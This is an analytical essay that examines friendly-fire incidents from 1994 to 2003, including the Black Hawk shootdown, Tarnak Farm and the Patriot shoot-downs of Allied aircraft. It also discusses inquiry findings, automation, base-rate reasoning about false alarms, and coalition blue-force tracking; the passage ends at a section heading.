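On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode 4 reply. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. The reply was good evidence that the helicopters were friendly, because an Iraqi helicopter would not have had the key, and he gave it too little weight. A missing reply proves little by comparison, and one also preceded the loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003.

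### The official account, practical drift and mismatched models

The board president described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the lead pilot misidentifying the helicopters and the wingman failing to say that he had not identified them himself. An Air Force task force later named only two failures of crew performance, the AWACS crew's failure to provide an accurate air picture and the F-15 pilots' misidentification of their target. An official who took part in the disciplinary inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

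GAO found that the board had been too easy on the pilots. Their orders required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an attack. The pilots did not report the intercept, and the board's report omitted the requirement. The report also repeated a former commander's inaccurate testimony that the officer had no authority to make decisions. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he called off an attack. Officials also told GAO of an intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. Two F-16 pilots were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

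Congress had asked GAO to assess the investigations, not to reinvestigate the shoot-down. GAO interviewed the two F-15 pilots and members of the AWACS crew, but the Defense Department refused interviews with the officers who had investigated the suspected offences and decided what to do about them. As a result, GAO could not rule out improper pressure on the disciplinary process, but the refusal has little bearing on what each aircrew knew during the shoot-down.

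Scott Snook, a US Army officer who wrote a book on the shoot-down, asked why so many trained people had stopped following the written procedures. His explanation was practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written rules. Planners write rules for moments when every unit depends on the others. Because such moments are rare, each unit finds shortcuts that suit its daily work and nothing goes wrong, but it still assumes that the other units follow the rules. When the units suddenly do depend on each other, those assumptions all turn out to be wrong at the same time.

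Much of the record fits this account. Keeping helicopters with one controller saved two handovers on short trips, and it was harmless while the Black Hawks stayed near the border. The Mode 1 code is a similar case. Snook's account of the AWACS cabin is weaker. He blamed a broken terminal for separating two controllers who usually sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that the helicopters normally stayed with the same controller even when the two were in their usual seats.

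In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, safety is a problem of control. An organisation sets constraints, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft", and people or machines at each level must enforce them. To do so, each controller needs a model of the process it controls, covering the present state and the effects of its own actions. Feedback keeps the model accurate. An accident can happen when a model no longer matches the process, or when two controllers of the same process have different models and nobody notices.

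On 14 April, the F-15 pilots' model of the zone contained no friendly helicopters, while the controller's model placed them near the border. Two groups on the AWACS also disagreed about who had to identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance staff said that they identified aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controllers said that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Each group could therefore leave an unknown contact over northern Iraq to the other, and more data would not have settled who was responsible.

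The two theories are compatible, since drift is one way for models to diverge. STAMP also covers feedback, such as the commander's misleading experience at the F-16 briefings. But it is designed to find everything that could be changed to prevent another accident, and it finds flaws at every level, so it cannot by itself show whether the missing information mattered more than the pilots' haste.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

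Late on 17 April 2002 (GMT), Canadian infantry in a US-led task force were firing live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp south of Kandahar airfield. Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) found that the soldiers had followed all of the task force's coordination procedures.

The exercise was well known locally. According to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events* (2002), the soldiers had booked the range about a week in advance and had a sentry in the airfield's control tower with a radio link to the range. Less than an hour before the attack, the tower stopped the firing for 16 minutes while aircraft came in. Local deconfliction therefore worked for traffic at Kandahar, but the two F-16s were only passing by on their way to refuel, and an AWACS was directing them.

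The pilots knew about neither the exercise nor the range. In its *Detailed Findings* (2002), the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry criticised their squadron for filtering out airspace information that might have prevented the attack. The AWACS crew did not know about the range either, so the squadron's filtering cannot have been the only gap. Canada withheld parts of the board's summary for reasons of privacy, operational security and possible harm to US military justice decisions, according to the Department of National Defence's catalogue entry, *Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry final report* (2002). One withheld passage follows the question of how well ground and air forces had coordinated. The findings show that the task force and the control tower had the information and that the AWACS crew and both pilots did not, but they do not trace every step between them.

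| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21:21 | The pilots see ground fire and report it |
| 21:23:34 | The wingman asks to attack with his cannon |
| 21:23:42 | The AWACS tells the pilots to stand by |
| 21:23:45 | The lead pilot reminds him to make sure that the target is not friendly |
| 21:25:00 | The AWACS orders "hold fire" and asks for details |
| 21:25:04 | The wingman reports men and an artillery piece firing at the aircraft, and declares self-defence |
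| 21:25:39 | He releases a 500-pound laser-guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits, killing four soldiers and injuring eight |
| 21:26:11 | A controller orders the pilots to disengage: "Friendlies Kandahar" |

The soldiers had no artillery piece and were firing at ground targets with weapons that could not threaten the aircraft at their height. The wingman should also have supplied some of the missing information himself, but he had not marked the position of the fire properly and could not send its coordinates. The Canadian board concluded that this made it harder for the AWACS and the air operations centre to connect his report with the exercise. The estimate he gave after the attack placed the fire five to six nautical miles from the range.

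### Two boards on the same bombing

A US-led coalition board investigated in parallel. According to *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002), a US military news story, the board's main finding was that the two pilots caused the attack by failing to exercise flight discipline, which led them to break the rules of engagement. The board also found that failings in their immediate command contributed to the attack but did not cause it.

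The Canadian board also held that the pilots' actions were the primary cause. Its president, the retired general Maurice Baril, reasoned that they were the two people in a position to stop the chain of events. The Irish Times' *US pilots blamed in Canadian Afghan deaths* reported that the board found them "solely to blame", which goes further than the board's detailed findings. In those findings, the board also criticised the squadron's planning. It considered the wingman's failure to recognise a training exercise central to the tragedy, and concluded that knowing about the range might have changed the decision dramatically.

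The boards' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected inquiries would be, because they exchanged raw evidence and most of the early technical data came from the coalition board. One of the coalition board's two presidents was also a Canadian general who had begun as a member of the Canadian board. However, the boards analysed the evidence separately, under an arrangement meant to keep either from influencing the other. Their findings differ mainly in emphasis. The coalition's public account concentrates on discipline, while the Canadian findings give more space to what the crews did not know.

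### Missing information or hasty action

If the AWACS crew had told the pilots in 1994 that two friendly Black Hawks were somewhere ahead, that alone would almost certainly have prevented the attack. It would also have changed how the pilots interpreted what they saw. Pilots who start with different expectations about whether an aircraft is friendly can draw opposite conclusions from the same brief view, as can two classifiers trained on different mixes of vehicles.

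The pilots in 1994 had a poor view of the Black Hawks. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman for two to three. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that resembled a Hind's weapons, and the pilots had trained on photographs taken from the ground that showed the helicopters without those tanks. The Canadian board thought that at Tarnak Farm, too, expectation had helped the wingman see a weapon that did not exist. Telling him about the firing range would probably have prevented the attack, though less certainly than a warning would have in 1994, because he would still have had to connect the flashes below with it.

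The other test is to suppose that the crews still lacked the fact but followed their orders. At Tarnak Farm, the wingman would fairly clearly have learned of the friendly forces before bombing if he had held fire for a little over a minute. The controller's warning about them came 71 seconds after the order to hold fire and 32 seconds after the bomb's release. A pilot under attack may fire in self-defence despite such an order, but the Canadian board found that the wingman's manoeuvres did not match the expected reaction to a threat, and both aircraft could have flown on.

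Delaying the attack might not have prevented the 1994 shootdown. The lead pilot was in no danger from the helicopters, and one officer told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. A second pass might have revealed the US markings. But the AWACS crew had already overlooked several minutes of IFF replies, and GAO found it difficult to predict whether a report to the officer aboard would have changed the outcome. That officer had overheard the pilots preparing to identify the helicopters and was thinking about an Iraqi trap. He did not intervene because he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon.

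The Black Hawk case therefore better supports the missing-information explanation, while Tarnak Farm better supports the view that the crew acted too soon, although the two explanations are compatible. In the Black Hawk case, the board president found that the lead F-15 pilot had acted within the rules of engagement but had breached the separate order to report. After the shoot-down, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order and put compatible radios in the Black Hawks, but they also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters.

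For automated weapons, the distinction affects which remedy to choose. Engineers can make a machine obey an order to hold fire every time, which would have prevented the bombing at Tarnak Farm. If they also let it fire in self-defence, a mistaken threat label could override the order, just as the wingman's mistake did. A pause helps only if someone who has the missing fact and knows it is their job to pass it on can get it to the weapon before the pause ends.

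The investigations do not attribute either attack to a refusal to share secrets. The Black Hawks, the F-15s and the AWACS all belonged to the United States, and the Canadians had booked their exercise with a US-led task force. Gaps in the Canadian summary leave some doubt about Tarnak Farm. In the Black Hawk case, though, information about the helicopters was already aboard the AWACS, which was in radio contact with the F-15s, and no rule prevented the crew from sharing it.

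## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot radar. In these cases a computer first classified the friendly forces as hostile, whereas in the friendly fire cases of 1994 and 2002 pilots had misidentified them by sight. Human crews supervised the Patriot and engineers had written its criteria, so the 2003 cases are direct evidence about automated weapons, not learned AI.

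A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control van. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, his paper for CNAS, Hawley argues that Patriot works in lower and more cluttered air, where software is far more likely to misjudge what it is tracking.

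Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### How a battery took a Tornado for a missile

RAF Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March, it had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's radar display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the track, received no IFF reply and launched.

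The Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry lists eight contributory factors. Five of them concern the battery.

| Contributory factor | What the RAF board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Far too broad for the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
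| Autonomous operation | The crew could not see the wider air picture |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew flying without IFF was misleading |

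The criteria were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land matched them. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that applies Leveson's accident model to the case, describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, so it had already helped produce the missile label that it seemed to confirm when the Patriot crew queried the track and got no answer.

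The Tornado most likely failed to answer identification queries because of a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during its mission. McCarthy found no sign that anyone checked its replies at a later control point, so the fault may have lasted the whole flight unnoticed.

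McCarthy treats the unencrypted Mode 1 as a backup that could have made up for the lack of a Mode 4 reply. This is doubtful because the same transponder replies in both modes, so a power failure could have disabled both. The board claimed only that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely.

The missing data link was probably the more serious gap. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The link would normally have carried the Mode 1 codes and identifications from other sensors, such as those on an AWACS. McCarthy points out that without it, the crew could recognise a friendly aircraft only by Mode 4. The board thought that if the crew had known more about the wider situation, they would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as a friendly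 aircraft with a broken IFF.

The radio relay was too slow for questions during an engagement, but McCarthy argues that headquarters could have used it beforehand to have the crew narrow the criteria. Operators could do this by typing new values into the system. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) uses the Tornado's loss to warn that a similar error in a machine-learning model could lie in its training data and weights.

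According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Both the board and Hawley had seen inquiry evidence, but neither defines the interval, so they may have been timing different things. The crew could have watched the track a little longer if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the label.

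The RAF board found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. It also found that the Tornado's navigator had not switched off the IFF, either by accident or on purpose. These findings contradicted early rumours. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery, recalls in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that the first word to reach the battery blamed the dead airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft, but the board found that it had followed the published speed and height procedures.

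US Central Command, which ran the war, also cleared the Patriot crew of negligence. But it blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the shoot-down had no single cause. The British account is better, because a failed transponder explains why the crew could not recognise the Tornado as friendly, but not why software classified a large aircraft as a missile or why nobody else could correct the mistake.

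### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the firing logic on automatic. This precaution failed on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq, when two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

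The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself, and the matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

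Hawley gives a different account in his CNAS paper. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were on automatic, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the predicted intercept point, the interceptor turned on its seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

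The two accounts disagree about whether the batteries were tracking the jet or nothing. They also seem to disagree about the order, since the Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to a passage from Central Command's summary in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery only to "launch status", after which two missiles left the launchers. The summary also states that the soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. Its wording supports Hawley's account of the order. Further evidence may not exist, because according to Riggs none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

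The standby rule gave a human a decisive step, but the effect of that step depended on which mode the batteries were in. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have been a harmless preparation. The command centre and the batteries needed the same information about the mode, and the order suggests that they did not have it.

The same night, according to Riggs, White's companion aircraft changed from an unknown track to a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. The battery's officers were ordered to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The crew of the battery that shot down White could in principle have called up the same data, which would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile, but they believed they had only seconds before impact. The next day, their screen showed fifteen missiles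 at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but the officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

Riggs had left the battery by then and relies on unnamed Army sources for these events. His article also gives two different accounts of how the Tornado appeared on Patriot screens, and neither matches the RAF board's. But he had seen false missile tracks himself in Kuwait before the invasion, and had watched a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" when the target was a Navy F/A-18. According to an internal Army report he cites, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had told the aircrews either.

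An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, and Central Command took no disciplinary action. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. That prevented further accidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the restriction was imposed.

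### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the missile damaged the radar but caused no casualties. Government Executive reports that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy aircraft.

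The pilot also made a mistake. According to the Defense Science Board, he fired on what he believed was an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking him but not that it belonged to a Patriot. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. Firing was a reasonable response to a radar lock over enemy territory, and it may have saved his life if the battery was preparing to fire.

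Other aircrews had found a slower remedy when a Patriot locked on to them. According to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, they manoeuvred hard and called the AWACS radar aircraft to have the battery break the lock. A person on the AWACS thus linked two systems that could not identify each other. This worked only if someone was at the battery's controls to take the call, and the crew near Najaf had taken cover.

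### Three shortfalls and a base rate

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis had no shared view of the air because they lacked the links, a way to match one another's tracks, and an overall design for sharing that view. Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check the data behind these findings.

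In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot fire units, which engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every unit could have tracked every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts 54 batteries, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

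Two wrongful shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Hawley instead compares them with the number of times US units fired, and 2 of those 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That share depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 200 ballistic missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 1 per cent. An engagement that relies on the system's label is therefore more likely to be against a friendly aircraft when enemy attacks are rare.

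A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose Patriot labels one in 10,000 friendly flights as hostile, along with every real missile. Both rates are assumptions, since the public investigations don't give measured figures.

False alarms: 41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1

Share of hostile labels that are wrong: 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 0.31

A system that is right about 9,999 friendly flights in 10,000 would therefore still be wrong almost a third of the time when it reported a missile. Friendly flights outnumber missiles by more than 4,500 to 1, so there would be only about 2.2 real missiles for every friendly flight mislabeled as one.

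If a second source's errors are independent of the first's, and it catches 90 per cent of the false alarms and never rejects a real missile, adding it leaves 0.41 false alarms. The share of wrong labels then falls to 0.41 / 9.41, or about 4 per cent. Making the first source ten times as accurate would have the same effect.

The F/A-18 case shows why a second source needs to be independent of the first. The second battery's report looked like independent confirmation, but it came from the same type of radar and software and repeated the error. If both sources make the same error in half of the false alarms, and the second still catches 90 per cent of the rest, it catches only 45 per cent of all false alarms.

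| Sources (all error rates are assumptions) | False alarms left | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4.1 | 31% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.41 | 4% |
| Two, sharing the cause of half the errors | 2.26 | 20% |
| Two, sharing the cause of every error | 4.1 | 31% |

In the last row, the second source removes no false alarms, but the crew becomes more confident, as the crews near Karbala did.

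The real rate of false labels was probably worse than one in 10,000. Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the war in the hundreds, many of them not caused by any aircraft. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, 96 per cent of the missile labels would have been wrong. The crews evidently dismissed nearly all of the false ones. The anti-radiation missile label, which led to the Tornado being shot down, may have been even less reliable. None of the official summaries mentions a real anti-radiation missile attack on a Patriot battery, and if there was none, every such label was false. The RAF board's call for criteria based on the known Iraqi threat can be read as a demand that the software take the base rate into account.

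A second source can also mistakenly dismiss a real missile. If it had dismissed one in ten, the batteries would have ignored, on average, about one of the nine Iraqi missiles. As far as the crews knew, any of the nine might have carried a chemical warhead.

### Better IFF, better links or more operator control

The RAF board states that a Mode 4 reply from a working IFF would have prevented both the classification and the engagement of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired and was puzzled that such a well-known weakness had never been robustly fixed. But even Mode 5, its later replacement, might not have helped White. If Hawley is right that the batteries were tracking something that wasn't there, a query to that track would probably have gone unanswered, however good the equipment on White's jet. IFF also didn't help the F-16 pilot, who needed to identify a radar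 on the ground.

More querying can make identification worse. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive reports that aircraft transponders jammed in earlier exercises and tests because they received too many electronic queries. The briefing favoured "procedural" identification, such as areas set aside for friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board also asked for safe return corridors. A corridor works even when a transponder is dead, provided that the route planners and the missile crews use the same map. In 2003 the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a land commander in Kuwait commanded the Army's Patriots. The two headquarters had exchanged liaison officers, but the return procedures still did not account for the Patriot positions.

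The Tornado case gives the strongest support for connecting the batteries. Even with the aircraft's IFF dead, an AWACS or a control centre could have recognised it by its route, providing a second source with largely independent errors. McCarthy therefore recommends that the Army reconsider letting batteries operate alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. In its briefing, the Army went further and said every effort should be made to avoid operating batteries alone.

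Near Karbala, though, the batteries were linked, and the mistake spread through the links. Linking systems helps most when it adds a different kind of sensor, and it requires a shared method of deciding which tracks are the same object. Coyle had reported in 1995 that the services and their weapons used different message formats, terminology and algorithms for matching tracks. The U.S. Army responded to the war with satellite radios for battalion command posts and software to identify, classify and match tracks better. Neither would have delivered the warning from Jordan, which required one unit to tell others about a fault.

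Hawley attributes the shoot-downs to problems that began long before the war, starting with "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach crew training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for its "rote drills". *Machine Failing* (2024) also uses the Patriot cases to trace military accidents to flaws in acquisition and software development. On this reading, the people who developed and acquired the system and trained its crews were better placed than the operators to prevent the shoot-downs.

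Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over firing. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 is the best evidence for their view, if Riggs's sources are right. The Tornado case supports it less clearly, because the Patriot crew did decide to launch and followed their rules in doing so. An additional firing control would not have told them what the target was. More time might have, as the RAF board suggests, but only because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

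Hawley accepts much of this. In his CNAS paper he writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. He also accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires automatic fire, because human operators would be overwhelmed. The control he wants therefore depends on crews skilled enough to know when the software tends to be wrong and how to question it. CNA (2018) likewise doubts that having a human make the decision to fire would solve every problem, and *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that human control over air defence systems has become meaningless in some situations.

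The three remedies depend on each other. A skilled operator with no link can only wait or guess, and a crew that trusts its software will take matching errors on the link as proof. An outside identification would have been the most useful addition in the Tornado case. The F/A-18 case most needed a crew and a command centre that understood their own settings and had reason to doubt the track. The warning from Jordan could have given them that reason.

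The Army tried several of these remedies together in an operational test after unit training in 2005 and 2006. The test combined new Patriot software with a larger command post that would take over the decision to fire. Hawley, whose team evaluated the test, found that shoot-downs of friends, dropped tracks and lost connections like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. He blamed this partly on the test unit's inadequate training. The Army later had crews practice with incidents like those in Iraq and taught them to question the system's labels. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script, and that he was no longer sure what training would adequately prepare crews to supervise such a system.

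## Tracking friendly forces across a coalition, 2002 to 2017

With blue-force tracking, friendly units report their positions before anyone aims at them, which gives operators information that better training did not give Patriot crews. US forces used it in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and NATO then spent more than a decade trying to connect the trackers of different countries. People read the maps and made the decisions, so this record is evidence about the data an automated system could use, but only indirect evidence about how the system would use it.

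### From satellite fix to map symbol

The most widely used tracker in Iraq in 2003 was a US Army system whose satellite version soldiers called Blue Force Tracker. *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes how a position report travels. A GPS receiver finds the vehicle's position, and a transmitter sends it by satellite to a data centre. The centre combines it with all the other reports and sends the result by satellite to every vehicle on the network, where a computer shows each friendly unit as a symbol on a map.

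A vehicle sent a new report every five minutes, or after moving 800 metres, according to the Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), a Pentagon study of US and British ground forces in Iraq. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would report every 72 seconds. If reports had arrived instantly, a vehicle's symbol would never have been more than 800 metres from its true position.

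Reports did not arrive instantly. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) puts the delay at often up to five minutes. Soldiers told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004) that their own position updated within 10 to 15 seconds but that other units' positions took several minutes. The cause was the route, as the U.S. Army's *Army to upgrade force-tracking system* explains: each report made several satellite hops to reach a distant operations centre and return. The resulting error is easy to work out:

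error = speed × age of the report = 40 km/h × 5/60 h = 3.3 km

This is an upper limit, since the vehicle may have followed a bend or stopped. But the position shown becomes more out of date until the next report replaces it. With a five-minute delay and 72 seconds between reports, the error can reach 4.1 kilometres.

The second version of the tracker relayed reports through a ground station and cut the delay from minutes to seconds. StrategyPage reports a delay of ten seconds or less after a 2011 software update. Satnews (2009) reported the manufacturer's figure of one update every two seconds at best, which excludes the time a report spends in transit.

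| Age of the report | Vehicle at 40 km/h | Helicopter at 200 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 22 m | 111 m |
| 10 seconds | 111 m | 556 m |
| 1 minute | 667 m | 3.3 km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 16.7 km |

The right-hand column shows why aviators were less satisfied than tank crews. In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system’s next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), the official in charge of the aviation version conceded that the lag kept it from meeting its stated requirement, though he thought it had been good enough for five years.

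Troops could mark minefields and roadside bombs on the shared map, but the markers did not update reliably. According to StrategyPage, soldiers began to lose faith in the system after repeatedly finding no bombs where the map showed them.

### Why a tracker is not IFF

Thomas Plavcan, the deputy manager of the Army's project, told AFCEA that the tracker was not a true identification friend or foe system, because its data was not real-time and troops would need a quicker response to a query. If a gunner sees a vehicle two kilometres away, the symbols on the map may be off by as much as 3.3 kilometres. A friendly symbol at the vehicle's position could belong to a different vehicle that has since driven off, or the vehicle could be a friend whose symbol still shows its earlier position.

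An identification friend or foe (IFF) system tries to get a reply from the object in a gunner's sights. A tracker instead gives the gunner a list of friendly forces, and the gunner must work out which of them, if any, is in the sights. Shorter delays make this matching easier, but the gunner still has to do it. A 2007 British government report, quoted in Defense One's *Blue force blues*, concluded that the inevitable time lag would limit the value of trackers for positively identifying targets.

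The gunner also needs to know how much an empty patch of map means. The system showed only vehicles with similar equipment, as the Pentagon's test office noted in DOT&E's *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I*. Take an invented case in which a vehicle is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and every working tracker shows up in the right place. If c is the share of friendly vehicles with a working tracker, then

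probability that a vehicle with no symbol is friendly = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

With one friendly vehicle in ten equipped, the probability is 0.47, so the gunner has learned almost nothing from the empty map. With nine in ten equipped it is 0.09, which is still high for a decision to fire. Breakdowns also lower c. DOT&E found that the system, including the radios and other government-supplied equipment it relied on, averaged 96 to 113 hours between essential failures, against a requirement of 500. The Army had cancelled the formal test in 2003 because the test unit went to war. DOT&E nevertheless rated the system effective, based largely on reports from soldiers who had used it.

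A slow tracker can still prevent an attack. Delay does no harm when the friendly unit is standing still, as the Canadians were on their firing range at Tarnak Farm. *Beyond the Wild Blue-On-Blue* (Gebara 2006), a paper by a US Air Force pilot, argues that those soldiers might have lived if they had carried trackers and the F-16s had displayed their positions. The wingman had misplaced the ground fire by several miles, so the symbol might not have convinced him that the fire was friendly, but it would have given him a reason to ask. The Black Hawks shot down in 1994 are a stronger example. Mountains hid them from the AWACS radar but would have been less of an obstacle to a satellite overhead. Even a symbol misplaced by 15 kilometres would have shown the F-15 pilots that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

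Neither benefit was available in 2003, because the tracker's data did not reach the aircraft. Gebara notes that bomber crews flying from Missouri received their briefing on friendly ground positions about 24 hours before dropping their bombs. If a headquarters gave them a new target on the way, they had to ask by radio where friendly troops were.

### Many trackers, few allied users

A Marine officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the US services alone brought as many as nine blue-force trackers to Iraq, and that these often could not share information. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) examined the wider communications problem. It found that ground forces had arrived in Iraq with several trackers that did not work together, according to Route Fifty's *GAO cites barriers in military communications* (2004).

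The two main US tracking systems, one Army and one Marine Corps, had opposite weaknesses. The Army's used satellites, so it worked at any distance but could not carry classified information. The Marines' was secure and had more capacity but relied on line-of-sight radio relays that fast-moving troops outran. According to Defense Update's *Tactical Operations Center Performance*, the two systems offered the same functions but could not communicate with each other. In August 2003, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior US officers, ordered the Army and Marine Corps to merge them. Five years later, Defense One still described interoperability among the services as a problem.

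Britain avoided a mismatch by leasing the American system. The defence ministry had preferred that US soldiers ride with British units and bring their own sets, so that British troops would not need training, but it doubted that Washington would agree. Britain received 47 sets for a force of 34,000. American contractors fitted them in Kuwait in February and March 2003, some five days before the invasion. Training lasted an hour or two.

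Researchers from the Office of Force Transformation interviewed officers from both armies and asked how much of the improvement from all their new equipment was due to the tracker. The 21 British respondents gave an average of 12 per cent, and the eight Americans gave 58 per cent. These are impressions from a small sample, and the two armies had fought in different conditions. British units stayed within about 70 kilometres, where their ordinary radios worked, while some American units were up to 200 kilometres forward and had no link except the tracker. The main American division also had about three times as many sets as comparable British forces.

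A British brigade and US Marines had identical trackers and planned to use them to coordinate a handover of ground. When Iraqi forces engaged the Marines elsewhere, the two sides disregarded the trackers and sent liaison officers instead. The researchers found no tactical-level example of the tracker making a coalition operation easier, although they had no access to special forces. The tracker worked better at higher headquarters, several levels above the troops in combat. There, a one-way connection carried positions from the unclassified tracker into a secret network that combined several sources and gave the fullest picture of the coalition.

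### The claim about friendly fire deaths

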